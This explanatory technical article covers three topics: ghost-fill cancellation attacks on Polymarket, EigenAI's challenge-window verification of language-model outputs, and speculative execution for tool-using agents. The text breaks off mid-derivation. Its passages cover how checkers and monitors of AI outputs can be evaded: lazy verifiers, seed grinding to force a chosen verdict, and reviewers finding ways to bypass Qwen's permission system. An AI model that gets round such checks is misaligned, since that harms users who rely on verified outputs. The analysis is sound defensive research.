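On February 12, 2026, Polymarket added markets that last only five minutes, according to its *Changelog*. In the Bitcoin version, traders bet on whether the price will end the five minutes up or down.

Suppose a few seconds remain and Bitcoin is almost at its starting price. A trader signs an order to buy 1,000 "Up" shares at 50 cents each. The operator checks that the trader's wallet holds the $500, matches the order with a market maker (a trader who constantly offers to buy and sell), and reports the match to both sides. The five minutes end with Bitcoin slightly down while the settlement transaction is still waiting for a place in a block, so the trader is about to pay $500 for shares that are now worthless.

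But the money is still in the trader's wallet. Until April 2026, every order also carried a nonce, a number that had to equal a counter in the exchange contract. Traders could raise their own counter at any time, which canceled all their earlier orders. Pending transactions on Polygon are public, and those that offer a higher fee usually go first. The trader therefore sees the pending settlement and raises the counter in a transaction with a higher fee, which gets into the block first. The order's nonce no longer matches the counter, so the settlement fails. The trader keeps the $500, and the market maker loses the winning trade.

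Shen and colleagues use the term "ghost fill" for a trade that the exchange reports as filled even though no money or shares change hands. The contract worked correctly. It aborted because the facts had changed, as Atomix does with a stale read. Aborting is a good defense when nobody wants the transaction to fail, but here one side profits from the failure.

If Bitcoin had gone up, the trader would simply have let the trade settle and collected $1,000 for $500. The check-to-commit gap therefore gives the trader a free option, the right to go through with a trade without any obligation to do so. Its value is easy to calculate if the price p equals the true probability of winning and trading fees are ignored. An ordinary buyer gains 1 − p with probability p and loses p with probability 1 − p, which averages out to zero. If the buyer can cancel a share s of the losing trades, the expected profit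 per share becomes

p(1 − p) − (1 − s)(1 − p)p = s · p(1 − p)

At a price of 50 cents, a trader who can cancel every losing trade expects to make 25 cents per share, or $250 on this order. A trader whose cancellations work only half the time still expects to make $125. *Ghost-Filled Orders* (Chen, Long and Su, 2026) puts the average cost of the canceling transaction at less than two cents.

Unlike a challenge window, which is meant for disputing wrong results, this gap let one party withdraw from a perfectly good trade.

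### Two million failed settlements

Shen and colleagues collected all 2,037,304 failed settlements on Polymarket from August 15, 2025, to August 15, 2026. These were about 0.3% of all settlements, estimated from the average daily volume, but they were concentrated in a few months of 2026. The failure rate reached 8.5% on the worst day and 24.3% (23,596 of 97,048) in the worst hour, which was on May 4.

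The researchers replayed each transaction to find which check had failed, then looked for a participant's action that had caused it, such as moving money out of the wallet. On this basis, they attribute 994,196 failures (48.8%) to deliberate cancellation. Many of the others were accidents. A faulty fee check on Polymarket's side caused 21,076 of them, and some happened because traders placed several orders at once that together exceeded their balance.

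Traders' intent is hard to infer from the blockchain because it doesn't record when Polymarket's servers matched an order. The researchers' rule for withdrawals requires only that the trader moved the money after signing the order, so it may include some people who had innocent reasons. The team checked 1,527 cases by hand and found no errors, but the reviewers applied the same definition.

The losses avoided are more convincing evidence. The canceled orders were worth $141.3 million, counting each order once even if it failed repeatedly. If they had settled, their owners would have lost a net $103.7 million, or 73 cents on the dollar. If the cancellations had been unrelated to the outcome, they would have prevented about as much gain as loss.

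Chen and colleagues independently found the same imbalance. They examined 757,580 failures caused in the last minute of a market or after it closed. In 94% of them, the failure saved the trader from a loss. That share rose to 98–99% for failures caused after the close, when the result was already known. Across all the failures examined, traders avoided $61.3 million in losses and missed $380,000 in gains. The two studies cover overlapping periods and select failures differently, so their totals can't be added.

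Neither total measures the traders' profit, because many of them would presumably never have placed the orders without a way to cancel them, and the totals leave out what they earned on trades they let settle. The $103.7 million is closer to what the people on the other side should have won.

One account shows what the strategy can look like. It traded in 360 five-minute crypto markets and, by Shen and colleagues' count, canceled 120 times. It won 286 of the 287 positions it let settle. All of its matches are timestamped after the result was known, so some of these wins may have come from buying a known winner from someone slow to withdraw an offer, but either way the account took almost no risk.

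The cancellations also affected traders who had no part in the canceled order, because the operator often settles several orders in one transaction, and a single invalid order makes the whole transaction fail. Chen and colleagues found 64,604 bursts of failures, and in 77% of them a single address was responsible for at least nine-tenths of the failures. A burst can clear competing offers out of the order book, so the next buyer has to accept a bad price from whoever is left. The price briefly jumped or dipped in 64% of the 10,017 bursts with enough trades to compare. The researchers found no clear link between the addresses that canceled and the traders who profited from these swings.

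### Removing one way to cancel

At settlement, the contract checks four things that a trader could change after the match. Polymarket's first major repair, on April 28, 2026, was a new version of the exchange in which orders no longer carried a nonce. Shen and colleagues' counts of deliberate cancellations show what happened next:

| What the contract checks | How a trader makes the check fail | Old exchange, to April 28 | New exchange, to August 15 |
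|---|---|---|---|
| The order's nonce is current | Raise the counter | 25,790 | 0 |
| The wallet holds enough money | Move the money out | 127,844 | 15,218 |
| The exchange may take the money | Withdraw the allowance | 20,792 | 8,924 |
| The receiving wallet accepts the shares | Install code that rejects them | 47,524 | 748,104 |

The repair completely closed the route it targeted, but the new exchange had 862,423 failures of all kinds in its first week, nearly as many as the old one had in more than eight months.

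Most of the deliberate failures used the last method in the table. A wallet on Polygon can be a program. Before delivering shares to such a wallet, the token contract calls a function in it, and the delivery goes through only if the function returns a particular value. Traders replaced this function with one that failed. The wallet then blocks every delivery without further action, whereas a trader who relies on moving money out in time has to outbid each settlement. One such wallet caused 589 failures in about twelve seconds. Some versions could be switched on and off, so the trader could still accept winning trades.

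These traps also cost Polymarket money, because the operator pays the blockchain's fee even when a settlement fails. By design, many of them used up all the computation the operator had paid for. Shen and colleagues estimate that deliberate cancellations cost the operator about $162,000 in total, nearly all of it from these wallets.

Polymarket had already been banning accounts that openly raised their counters, so traders hid the same command inside more complicated wallet transactions. Bans are a weak defense anyway, because a new wallet costs almost nothing. The researchers linked deliberate cancellations to 47,441 addresses, 65% of which appeared in only one failed settlement. One source had funded 24,539 new wallets in five days.

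### Locking the money before settlement

A more thorough repair is to prevent the trader from changing the relevant facts after the match. Two-phase commit does this by making yes votes binding, whereas a match on the old exchange was more like a yes vote that the voter could take back.

On May 4, Polymarket introduced deposit wallets. Polymarket's *Deposit Wallets* explains that the owner signs each transfer, withdrawal or change of allowance and sends it to a relayer, a Polymarket server that submits it to the blockchain. Polymarket can hold back a transfer that would make a pending settlement fail.

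The daily failure rate fell from about 8% to 0.3% within two days. It averaged 0.04% for the rest of Shen and colleagues' study, or around 700 failures on a day of average volume. Polymarket banned many of the remaining attackers at the same time, and the study does not separate the effect of the bans from that of the change. Existing users could keep their older wallets, which could still be used to cause failures. Someone had created thirteen wallets just before the change, left them idle for several days, and then used them to cause 4,498 failures on May 9.

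In return, the operator gained power over withdrawals. Shen and colleagues describe the new wallets as controlled by the platform, while Polymarket states that each wallet remains under its signer's control. Both are partly right, because Polymarket cannot sign a transfer on the owner's behalf but can delay or refuse to submit one. Before this change, it could delay or refuse only orders.

Polymarket can also update the code of all wallets created after June 29, 2026 simultaneously. This lets it fix security flaws quickly, but a faulty or malicious update could change the conditions under which a wallet releases money. Owners can opt out by pausing the wallet, waiting a set period and then locking it to its current version, but they then receive no further security fixes. Chen and colleagues assume throughout their analysis that the operator is honest, and more depends on that assumption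 with deposit wallets.

A 2017 Hacking Distributed article had outlined a similar compromise, partly to protect traders who cancel an order. On the two exchanges it examined, someone else could still execute the order while the cancellation was waiting to reach the blockchain. Requiring the matching service's signature on every trade would prevent this. Users could still withdraw their money without the service's approval, which would protect them if it disappeared, but only after a delay that left time for pending trades to settle. The article conceded that such a service could trade ahead of its users, just as a conventional exchange can.

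Another solution is to run the exchange on its own blockchain, which would match and settle trades in a single step. Chen and colleagues point out that this would remove the gap. Users would then depend on whoever runs that blockchain, and if the exchange runs most of it, they would again have to trust one company.

Locking the order without locking the money can make the problem worse. Chen and colleagues tested three other prediction markets with their own small orders and made settlements fail on all three. One, a sports market, waited up to ten seconds between match and settlement to reduce the advantage of fast automated traders. During the delay, users could not cancel through the exchange's website or programming interface, but they could still move their money on the blockchain. Anyone who knew this had up to ten more seconds to watch the game before deciding whether to let the trade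 settle.

Polymarket also has a delay, but it comes before matching, which is safer because it doesn't lengthen the gap between match and settlement. *Polymarket Locks Taker Orders to Curb Automated Gaming* (2026) reports that from June 5, a trader who accepts an existing offer in certain crypto and finance markets can't cancel for 250 milliseconds. Polymarket holds the order during that time, then checks the balance and allowance again.

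### The same gap in NFT markets

Traders of NFTs, which are unique digital collectibles, have used the same arrangement since 2018. Buyers and sellers sign orders, a server matches them, and a contract settles the trade later. A buyer can also move the money away before settlement. Shen and colleagues found no ghost fills on an NFT marketplace, though their comparison included only one. A plausible explanation is that someone who agrees to pay $200 for a digital picture will usually find it worth about $200 a few seconds later, so canceling saves nothing.

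In a five-minute market, the same few seconds can take a share from 50 cents to zero. A developer might have copied the exchange code because it had worked for years in NFT trading, but prices there hardly moved. Shen and colleagues found 167 independent contracts on ten blockchains that reuse Polymarket's design and together hold at least $23 million in user funds. At one of these exchanges, 17.1% of settlements failed on the worst day. The researchers expect deliberate cancellation to spread to such exchanges if they become busy enough to make it profitable.

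The risk of a delay between agreement and settlement therefore depends on how much conditions can change in that time and who gains if they do. An agent reserving an ordinary office chair can probably tolerate a minute between the supplier's confirmation and the payment. If the agent is buying electricity at a price that changes every few seconds, the same delay gives the seller a reason to back out if the price rises.

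### Agents that act on a match too early

Traders are most exposed to a ghost fill when they have already acted on it. Arbitrage bots, programs that profit from inconsistent prices, do this routinely. Suppose exactly one of three teams will win a race, and "Yes" shares in the three teams cost 30, 30 and 35 cents. A bot that buys one of each pays 95 cents and is certain to receive $1. If the third purchase is a ghost fill, the bot holds shares in only two teams and is left with an unintended bet that one of them will win.

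According to Shen and colleagues, one person set such a trap in a market on women's speed skating, using ten wallets to post what looked like an arbitrage opportunity. A bot began buying. When the person canceled the orders, the bot sold its leftover shares at a loss to a low bid placed in advance by the same person, who later redeemed those shares for $4,415.

A language-model agent can make the same mistake if its trading tool returns "matched" and it reads this as "bought". Polymarket gives developers enough information to avoid this. Its interface lists five statuses for a trade, of which "matched", "mined" and "retrying" are provisional and "confirmed" and "failed" are final. A "mined" trade is in a block but could still be reversed. Shen and colleagues advise bots and AI agents to wait until the settlement is in a block before building on a trade, though waiting for "confirmed" is slightly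 safer.

The software around the model is the best place to enforce this. In Atomix, for instance, the trading tool's adapter could wait for confirmation before reporting success. If it reported success as soon as the trade was matched, Atomix might commit the transaction and send an email about a purchase that never happened.

The price of the second share may move while the agent waits for the first trade to settle. An agent that has to act sooner can record the first trade as pending and limit the total money that depends on pending trades. With a limit of $200, a ghost fill could still leave the agent holding an unwanted bet, but no larger than its owner had agreed to risk.

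## EigenAI: accepting an output now and re-running it if challenged

A challenge window is designed as a safeguard, unlike the wait that Polymarket's traders exploited. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models. An operator nobody has to trust runs a model and publishes the output at once. During the window, anyone can demand a re-run, and an operator caught cheating loses a deposit.

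### How an optimistic rollup works

The method comes from optimistic rollups, which process transactions away from Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and then post the results on it together with compressed transaction data. According to Berger, Felten and colleagues (2025), in *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs*, the three leading ones held over $30 billion in February 2025. A result becomes final in these steps:

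1. Someone posts a claim about the rollup's new state, such as everyone's balance after the latest transactions, together with a deposit. On Arbitrum, one of the three, this happens about once an hour.
2. During the challenge window, anyone can re-run the same transactions and post a competing claim.
3. If the claims differ, the two sides compare their results at the halfway point of the computation. If they agree there, the error is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. They keep halving until a single step is left.
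4. Ethereum runs that step itself. The loser forfeits the deposit.
5. If nobody objects before the window closes, the claim becomes final.

Halving the disputed steps each round, a method *Game of Coding* (2026) describes for machine learning, means that disputes take little work to settle. Two parties who disagree about a million steps need about 20 rounds to narrow the dispute to one step, and the blockchain runs only that step.

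### Why the major rollups wait seven days

The challenge window lasts a week to give a challenger's messages time to reach Ethereum, even if an attacker tries to keep them out. Re-running an hour of transactions takes less time than that.

In the worst case, which Berger and colleagues call strong censorship, the attacker controls so much of the money staked on Ethereum that it can decide which blocks count. The Ethereum community widely assumes that users would end such an attack within seven days through a hard fork, a rule change that would let them continue without the attacker. If the challenge window were shorter than that, a false claim might become final before the fork.

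Bribery is a more modest attack. Each block has a proposer who chooses its transactions, and an attacker can pay proposers to leave the challenger's messages out. In the simplest model that Berger and colleagues analyze, a challenger with budget D has to get N messages into T blocks, and each proposer takes the higher offer. The attacker can always win if its budget A satisfies

A ≥ D · (T − N + 1) / N

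and otherwise the challenger can. The challenger's best plan is to offer D/N for each message, which the attacker then has to match in T − N + 1 blocks. With 20 messages and a block every 12 seconds, the attacker needs about 14 times the challenger's budget if the window lasts an hour, 360 times if it lasts a day, and 2,500 times if it lasts a week.

A full challenge in EigenAI also goes through a blockchain, so the challenge window must be long enough to outlast censorship and allow a re-run. Alves and colleagues make the length configurable and do not give a value.

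### Why a re-run usually gives a different answer

A rollup can check whether two results match exactly, because the same transactions give the same balances on every machine. Language models normally lack this property. They run on GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel and round after each one, so the order of additions can change the result. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

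A GPU divides long sums among thousands of threads. The order in which it combines their results can depend on the chip, the software version and how many requests it is processing together. A different order can change the total slightly. A model chooses each token by comparing scores, so even a slight change can decide a near tie. The model then continues a different text, so one changed choice affects every later token, as Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable*.

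Under a strict comparison, an honest operator could therefore lose its deposit over a rounding error. EigenAI prevents this by fixing everything that could change the result:

- The operator and the checkers use the same type of GPU, with error-correcting memory switched on. Faulty memory had caused mismatches during development.
- The request specifies the exact version of the software, including the GPU driver.
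- Custom GPU code adds numbers in a fixed order, and threads never add to a shared total in whatever order they happen to finish.
- The request contains a seed, a number that determines all the model's random choices.

Another approach is to tolerate small differences. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes TAO, a system that lets GPUs run normally. In a dispute, TAO narrows the disagreement to one operation and checks whether the difference is within the limits for rounding errors. This avoids slower custom code, but a cheating operator might be able to hide small changes within those limits.

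### Who re-runs an output and who decides

The EigenAI operator encrypts the request and the output and publishes them with a signed receipt, which contains a hash of each. Outsiders can check that the record is unchanged but cannot read it, so they can't re-run the model themselves. In practice, the client who sent the request is best placed to notice that something is wrong.

A client or watchdog who wants a cheap check can ask for a light audit. A few randomly chosen members of EigenVerify, a network of checkers who have put up deposits of their own, then re-run the request. A light audit carries no penalty. If it finds a mismatch, someone can file a full challenge:

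1. The system selects a committee of checkers, weighted by the size of their deposits.
2. Each member starts an enclave, a protected area of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner should be unable to read.
3. Several parties each hold a share of the decryption key. They release their shares only to an enclave that proves it is running the approved software.
4. The enclave decrypts the request, runs the model again and compares the two outputs byte by byte.
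5. If at least two thirds of the committee report a match, the output stands. Otherwise the operator loses its deposit, and the committee's majority output replaces the disputed one.

Alves and colleagues write that one honest checker is enough to detect fraud, but a vote decides whether the output is reversed. They assume that honest parties hold at least two thirds of the deposits. A false output needs two thirds of the votes to stand, but slightly more than one third can cost an honest operator its deposit.

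*Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) stays closer to the original rollup. The two sides find the first layer of the model where their results differ, then the first matrix multiplication in that layer where they differ. A contract computes that multiplication to settle the dispute without a committee vote.

### Repeatability and overhead

Alves and colleagues ran 1,000 summary, reasoning and programming prompts on two separate machines with Nvidia H100 GPUs. For each run, they computed a hash of the prompt, the model's scores and the output. All the hashes matched across 10,000 runs. The outputs also stayed identical when they varied the number of requests processed together by 20% and when they ran unrelated jobs on the same GPUs. None of the results matched between an H100 and an older A100, although the scores differed by only about 0.0000001. Each type of GPU therefore needs its own group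 of checkers.

Fixing the order of additions slows computation only slightly. The custom matrix code was 2.4% to 4.1% slower than Nvidia's, and a complete model run took 1.8% longer.

Even so, 10,000 matches don't show that mismatches never happen. If the runs were independent, the true mismatch rate could be as high as 0.03%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, a service that produced a million outputs a day could have up to 300 mismatches daily even if the operator ran the model honestly, and the operator would lose its deposit if someone challenged any one of them. Alves and colleagues also report no measurements of a full challenge's cost or duration.

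### Proofs and trusted hardware

A provider can instead attach evidence to every output, so that nobody has to re-run anything. In a cryptographic proof, the provider publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The provider then expresses the whole computation as equations between whole numbers and answers random questions about them. A provider that changed even one step would almost certainly fail this check. A proof that also reveals nothing about private data, such as the weights, is called a zero-knowledge proof.

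Alves and colleagues dismiss such proofs as impractical because proving one pass through a large model takes minutes to hours, which was a fair description of older systems. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists one that needed almost 15 minutes for 2,048 tokens of a 13-billion-parameter model. In November 2026, Solberg's system, Sable, proved 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. That is still about 50 times as long as computing the tokens. The proof is 135 megabytes, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core.

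Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal the weights, so the system suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, hides the weights. Solberg reports that it handles a 400-billion-parameter model at about 111 tokens per second on one H100, but by default each proof confirms only one token of the answer. Song (2026) reports in *FlashProve-Next* that proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary server needs to read the same text.

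Both systems prove a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, so the provider has to serve that version to its customers. In Solberg's tests on the 32-billion-parameter model, the whole-number version chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. The whole-number versions of two newer models scored within two percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics.

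With trusted hardware, the provider runs the model inside an enclave, and the chip signs a statement of which program it ran. The client can check the signature immediately. The slowdown can be small. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a design that reduced it from 26 times to 1.09 times for an image-recognition model, though this is weak evidence about large language models. But the client has to trust the chip maker's secret keys and firmware, and assume that nobody can extract secrets by measuring the chip's timing or power use. Researchers have broken Intel's enclaves in this way. Enclaves matter less in EigenAI, where a broken one could expose private prompts but would not by itself decide a dispute.

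| | Re-run if challenged (EigenAI) | Cryptographic proof (Sable) | Trusted hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra computing for an unchallenged output | 1.8% | About 50 times the original run | 9% in one image-recognition test |
| Delay before the output is final | The whole challenge window | Just under two minutes | Almost none |
| What the client has to trust | That someone checks, and that two thirds of the deposits are in honest hands | The cryptography and its implementation | The chip maker and the chip's defenses |

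For large volumes, re-running challenged outputs takes far less computation than proving every output. If 1% of outputs went to a committee of 30, the committee's work would add an average of 0.3 model runs per output, compared with about 50 for a proof. But a proof is much faster than waiting out a challenge window of several days, and it works even if nobody is monitoring the outputs. For a single payment of $4,200, six cents for a proof is a small price to avoid the wait.

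Closed models, whose owners keep the weights secret, are also difficult to re-run. Song notes that a checker needs the weights, the full prompt and the seed, but customers of a closed model don't have the weights and have only part of the prompt. EigenAI's enclaves could keep the weights hidden, but the owner would have to let other people's machines load them.

### When checking stops paying

Optimistic systems depend on someone checking, and their success weakens the reason to do it. This problem is called the verifier's dilemma.

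Lee (2025), in *Looking for Attention*, cautiously estimates that running a rollup checker costs $600 a month, or about 14 cents for each ten-minute batch of transactions. If catching a fraud earns $10,000, a lone checker breaks even when fraud happens once every 500 days. If ten checkers share the reward, each gets $1,000 and breaks even only if fraud happens once every 50 days.

Suppose the operator has been honest for a year. Each checker has spent about $7,200 and earned nothing, and each can save $600 a month by leaving the work to the other nine. If all ten do this, nobody checks, and the operator can cheat without risk. The checkers' computers may still be online, so customers may not notice that the checking has stopped.

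A large deposit helps, but only up to a point. Let G be what the operator gains from a false output, S the deposit and π the probability that someone challenges it successfully. By the formula that Alves and colleagues use, cheating loses money on average when

π > G / (G + S)

With a gain of $1,000 and a deposit of $19,000, a 5% chance of being caught is enough to deter cheating. Raising the deposit to $99,000 lowers the threshold to 1%. But if nobody checks, the chance of being caught is zero and no deposit is large enough.

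EigenAI may pay small bounties for light audits out of its usage fees, which would cover some of the checkers' costs. But a lazy checker could skip the re-run and report a match, and that report would almost always be correct.

### Attention tests and deferred rewards

Lee's solution is to test the checkers at random. After the operator posts a result, the blockchain occasionally picks one checker, who has to supply two hashes that together produce the posted result. A checker who has processed the transactions knows these hashes, which can't be worked out from the posted result alone. A checker who doesn't answer in time pays a penalty.

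If a check costs c per batch, the penalty is F, there are N checkers, and a test follows a batch with probability q, checking is worthwhile when

c ≤ qF / N

This holds even if fraud never occurs. With ten checkers and a penalty of $498, tests on 0.28% of batches are enough. That is about two tests every five days, or one per checker roughly every 25 days. (Lee gives 75 days, which matches a monthly cost of $200 instead of $600.) With 100 checkers, the system would need ten times as many tests.

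Passing the test shows that a checker has the right data, but not that it could win a dispute. Lee mentions Kroma, a rollup where a configuration error in 2024 exposed this difference. A checker could presumably also buy the two hashes from someone else who had done the work. And the test would need changes for EigenAI, where a checker might have to supply the model's scores at a randomly chosen token.

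*Hollow Victory* (Lee, 2025) analyzes a weakness in the reward for catching fraud. When an honest checker challenges a false result, the cheating operator can also challenge it from a second account and arrange for that challenge to finish first. If the winning challenger gets a share α of the deposit D, the operator loses only (1 − α)D. With a $100,000 deposit and a 90% reward, the operator loses $10,000 instead of $100,000, and the honest checker gets nothing.

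A lower reward makes this trick less useful but also gives honest checkers less reason to check. Arbitrum guarantees the winner only 1% of the confiscated deposit, though its governing body can pay more. EigenAI also gives challengers a share of the operator's deposit, so it faces the same tradeoff.

Lee suggests paying the reward only after every challenge to the result has ended, under a fixed rule that favors whoever challenged first. The operator could then no longer win by finishing first, but it could still copy a pending honest challenge and outbid it with a higher fee, as Polymarket's traders did with pending settlements. To prevent this, checkers could first submit a hash of their decision and reveal the decision later. That takes two transactions instead of one, and the first may already suggest that something is wrong.

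### What a matching re-run proves

A matching re-run proves that the named model produced this output from this input, with this software and seed. The input can still be false and acting on the output can still cause harm, as in the earlier example of an invoice for work that was never done.

Alves and colleagues propose using EigenAI for agents that decide how prediction markets pay out. If such an agent reads a forged news report and declares the wrong winner, every honest checker who re-runs the model on that report will get the same wrong verdict. A cryptographic proof or an enclave would confirm that verdict just as reliably. The request can include hashes of the documents the model read, which prevents anyone from swapping them later but doesn't show that they were genuine.

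The client can also exploit the seed, because EigenAI lets the client choose it. If only 2% of runs produce the client's preferred winner, a client who privately tries 100 seeds has an 87% chance of finding one that does. The client can then officially submit the request with that seed, and it will pass every re-run. To prevent this, the market would have to fix the seed in advance or take it from a source that neither side controls.

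Re-running also leaves a gap when agents use tools. A re-run can repeat what the model did with a search result, but the same search may return something different the next day. Alves and colleagues plan to add signed records of tool calls to their receipts. Song states that FlashProve-Next does not guarantee that tool outputs are true.

In *AGNT2*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) design a blockchain on which agents buy services from one another. They note that disputes between agents typically concern quality, such as a worthless translation, rather than computation. Their system lets users challenge incorrect computations, but they leave disputes about quality for later work.

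### Effects that cannot wait

Alves and colleagues argue that verification is most valuable when an output triggers an irreversible action. But a challenge window protects against a false output in that case only if the agent waits for the window to close before acting. If a trading agent's operator substitutes a false output and the agent trades on it immediately, a successful challenge the next day corrects the record but does not reverse the trade.

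The operator's deposit doesn't necessarily help the victim either. EigenAI pays part of it to the challengers and checkers, and may destroy the rest or pay it into a common fund. The victim would need a separate right to compensation.

An invoice due in 30 days can wait in a queue for a week, and a prediction market can usually delay its payout. A payment that has to leave within the hour could use Sable's proof. An agent that has to trade within seconds can't wait for a challenge period or a proof, so trusted hardware is the only one of the three methods that can provide evidence before the trade.

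## Speculative execution: drafting actions ahead and keeping those that pass

An agent can prepare its next steps while it waits for a slow check or tool. In speculative execution, a faster source guesses the next actions and starts them on the provisional layer while a slower, trusted component is still working. When the trusted component finishes, the system keeps the guesses that pass a check and discards the rest. Processors similarly start on the instructions that will probably come next and drop the results if the program takes another path.

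In *Speculative Actions*, Ye, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) estimate that an agent spends 5 to 30 minutes on a research task and that two strong models need about an hour for a game of chess. In their system, a fast Speculator guesses what a slow Actor will return. For chess, both were GPT-5, set to reason briefly for the guesses and at length for the real moves. While one player computed its move, the Speculator guessed three moves and the other player started on a reply to each. One of the three guesses was right 54.7% of the time, and the games took 19.5% less time.

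This method can save at most half the time. After a correct guess, the next call is already running, but the system makes no new guess during that call, so it can avoid at most every second wait. If guesses take no time and are right with probability p, the saving approaches p/(1 + p), which is 35% at the hit rate in chess. Guessing several steps ahead raises this limit to p.

A wrong guess must have no lasting effect. Ye and colleagues therefore require that a discarded call either has no outside effect or can be rolled back, and *SPORK* (2026) speculates only with tools that read data. *Ghost Tool Calls* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a read can reveal information, since a search provider may log a query that the agent later discards.

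### Four checks before a result counts

A coding agent may wait minutes for a test suite to finish. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *TomasuLLM*, use this time with two additional models. One drafts the next tool call and the other predicts its output, so that drafting can continue before the call has finished. Each drafted call runs in a private copy of the workspace. The main agent still chooses every step. When it requests a call that has already run, TomasuLLM checks four things before returning the result:

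1. Action. The drafted call is exactly the one the main agent has requested.
2. Dependencies. The files that the call read have not changed, and any file it looked for without success is still missing.
3. Observation. The recorded output is intact, once the software has removed details that vary between runs, such as process numbers.
4. Effects. TomasuLLM can still apply the changes from the private copy to the real workspace.

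Suppose TomasuLLM checks the syntax of a file early, and the main agent then edits that file. The second check fails, so TomasuLLM discards the early result and reruns the syntax check. The main agent receives only the outputs of calls that ran, not predicted outputs.

TomasuLLM never drafts edits ahead of time, because their text depends on what the main agent has not yet read. It also holds back service restarts, final submissions and network requests that it cannot safely repeat.

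Speculation made the agent 1.31 times as fast on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 1.35 times as fast on 28 tasks from Terminal-Bench. On 18 longer projects, the average speed-up was 1.27. The agent solved 41.7% of the SWE-bench tasks both with and without speculation. The speed-up depends mainly on how much of the time is spent running tools. The agent worked 2.07 times as fast on a project where tools took 74% of the time, but only 3% faster on one where they took 3.6%. *ObsSpec* (2026), a system that predicts tool outputs, likewise reports savings of about 10% on terminal tasks and none on a task with few tool calls.

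Drafting ahead is faster, but the drafting models add about 90% to the GPU time. Yu and colleagues audited 4,010 checks and found no wrongly accepted result. With 95% confidence, the true error rate is below 0.075%, so 10,000 checks might still let seven wrong results through. The researchers also introduced 20 hidden dependencies to test whether the checks would catch them, and TomasuLLM accepted none of the affected results.

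### Isolated forks for the slow calls

*AOSPEC* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the slowest tool calls. In the recorded runs the researchers analyzed, the 17% of tool calls that lasted at least a second took up 97% of all tool time. The system, AOSpec, runs likely slow calls in isolated forks, which are separate copies of the agent's environment. It keeps a result only if the agent later requests the same call and the files are in the same state as when the fork began.

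This check is simpler than TomasuLLM's but discards more work, since a change to any file invalidates every open fork, even those that never read the file. Its advantage is that AOSpec can start a later call without guessing the calls before it, as long as those calls only read files. Guessing an exact sequence of five calls succeeded only 1.2% of the time, compared with 20.9% for a single call.

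AOSpec also predicts the outputs of running calls so the agent can continue provisionally. Together, the two methods cut average time by 11.8% for a model that takes 20 milliseconds per token and by 32.5% for one that takes 1 millisecond. The reduction is larger for the faster model because tools account for more of its total time. These figures come from replaying recorded runs, not live agents. AOSpec's check covers only files, so it leaves out calls that depend on something else, such as a remote service.

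Qwen Code, a coding agent, has an experimental feature that predicts the user's next request and can start work on it before the user submits it. According to Qwen's *Followup Suggestions*, this early execution is off by default. It runs in a private copy of the files, with limits on tool use. Qwen's *Prompt Suggestion Implementation Status* lists more than 20 problems that reviewers found and fixed over two phases of development, including ways to bypass the permission system.

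TomasuLLM and AOSpec check whether a guess matches what the main agent would have done, so they also preserve its mistakes. If the main agent issues a command to delete a live database, the drafting models neither cause nor prevent the deletion. A guarantee that holds when the main agent is untrusted needs a trusted component other than that agent.

### Certificate-gated prefix acceptance

*Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives that role to a conventional optimization program. Its method, certificate-gated prefix acceptance (CGPA), is for tasks with hard constraints, such as running a battery that must never fall below a minimum charge. The optimizer can compute a safe action at every step, but it is slow. A language model can quickly draft several steps, any of which may be unsafe or wasteful.

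CGPA has four parts:

- The proposal source drafts the next K actions. It can be a language model, a simple rule or an attacker, and it is the only untrusted part.
- The verifier simulates the draft one action at a time and stops at the first that would break a constraint.
- The value boundary is a quick estimate, V̂(s), of what the rest of the task will cost from state s if the optimizer makes all the remaining decisions.
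- The fallback solver is the optimizer, which supplies one safe action whenever CGPA accepts nothing from the draft.

A prefix is the first part of a draft, such as the first two of four actions. Among the prefixes that the verifier has found safe, CGPA carries out the longest one that satisfies

g + V̂(s′) ≤ V̂(s) + τ · |V̂(s)|

Here s is the current state, s′ is the state after the prefix, and g is the cost of the prefix. The left side is the estimated total cost of following the prefix and then switching to the solver. The right side is the estimated cost of using the solver from the start, plus a tolerance τ.

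The following numbers are invented. A home battery has to supply a house until midnight, and the value boundary estimates that the solver would need $10.00 worth of electricity from the grid. With a tolerance of 4%, the limit is $10.40. A language model drafts four hourly actions:

| Length of prefix | Cost so far | Estimated cost afterwards | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $1.20 | $8.90 | $10.10 | Acceptable |
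| 2 hours | $2.50 | $7.80 | $10.30 | Acceptable |
| 3 hours | $4.10 | $6.80 | $10.90 | Safe but too expensive |
| 4 hours | – | – | – | Unsafe, battery below its minimum |

CGPA carries out the first two actions, skipping two runs of the solver, and then gets a new draft. If the first action had failed, the solver would have computed the next hour's action.

### Why any proposal source will do

CGPA's safety proof relies on the verifier approving every action before CGPA carries it out, whether the action comes from the draft or the solver. If the verifier rejects the whole draft, the solver can, by assumption, always supply an action that passes. The proof doesn't depend on how the draft was produced, so it holds equally for a good model, a random one and an attacker.

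This works only if the verifier applies the safety rule exactly. If a learned model scored actions instead, with 0.5 or higher counting as safe and errors of up to 0.1, an unsafe action that deserves 0.45 could pass. CGPA uses its learned estimate only to judge cost, so an error can waste money but cannot make an unsafe action pass.

The cost limit takes a little more work. Suppose first that the estimate is exact, and call the true remaining cost V. If CGPA accepts a prefix that leads from state sᵢ to state sᵢ₊₁, the acceptance rule limits its cost to

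gᵢ ≤ V(sᵢ) − V(sᵢ₊₁) + τ · V(sᵢ)

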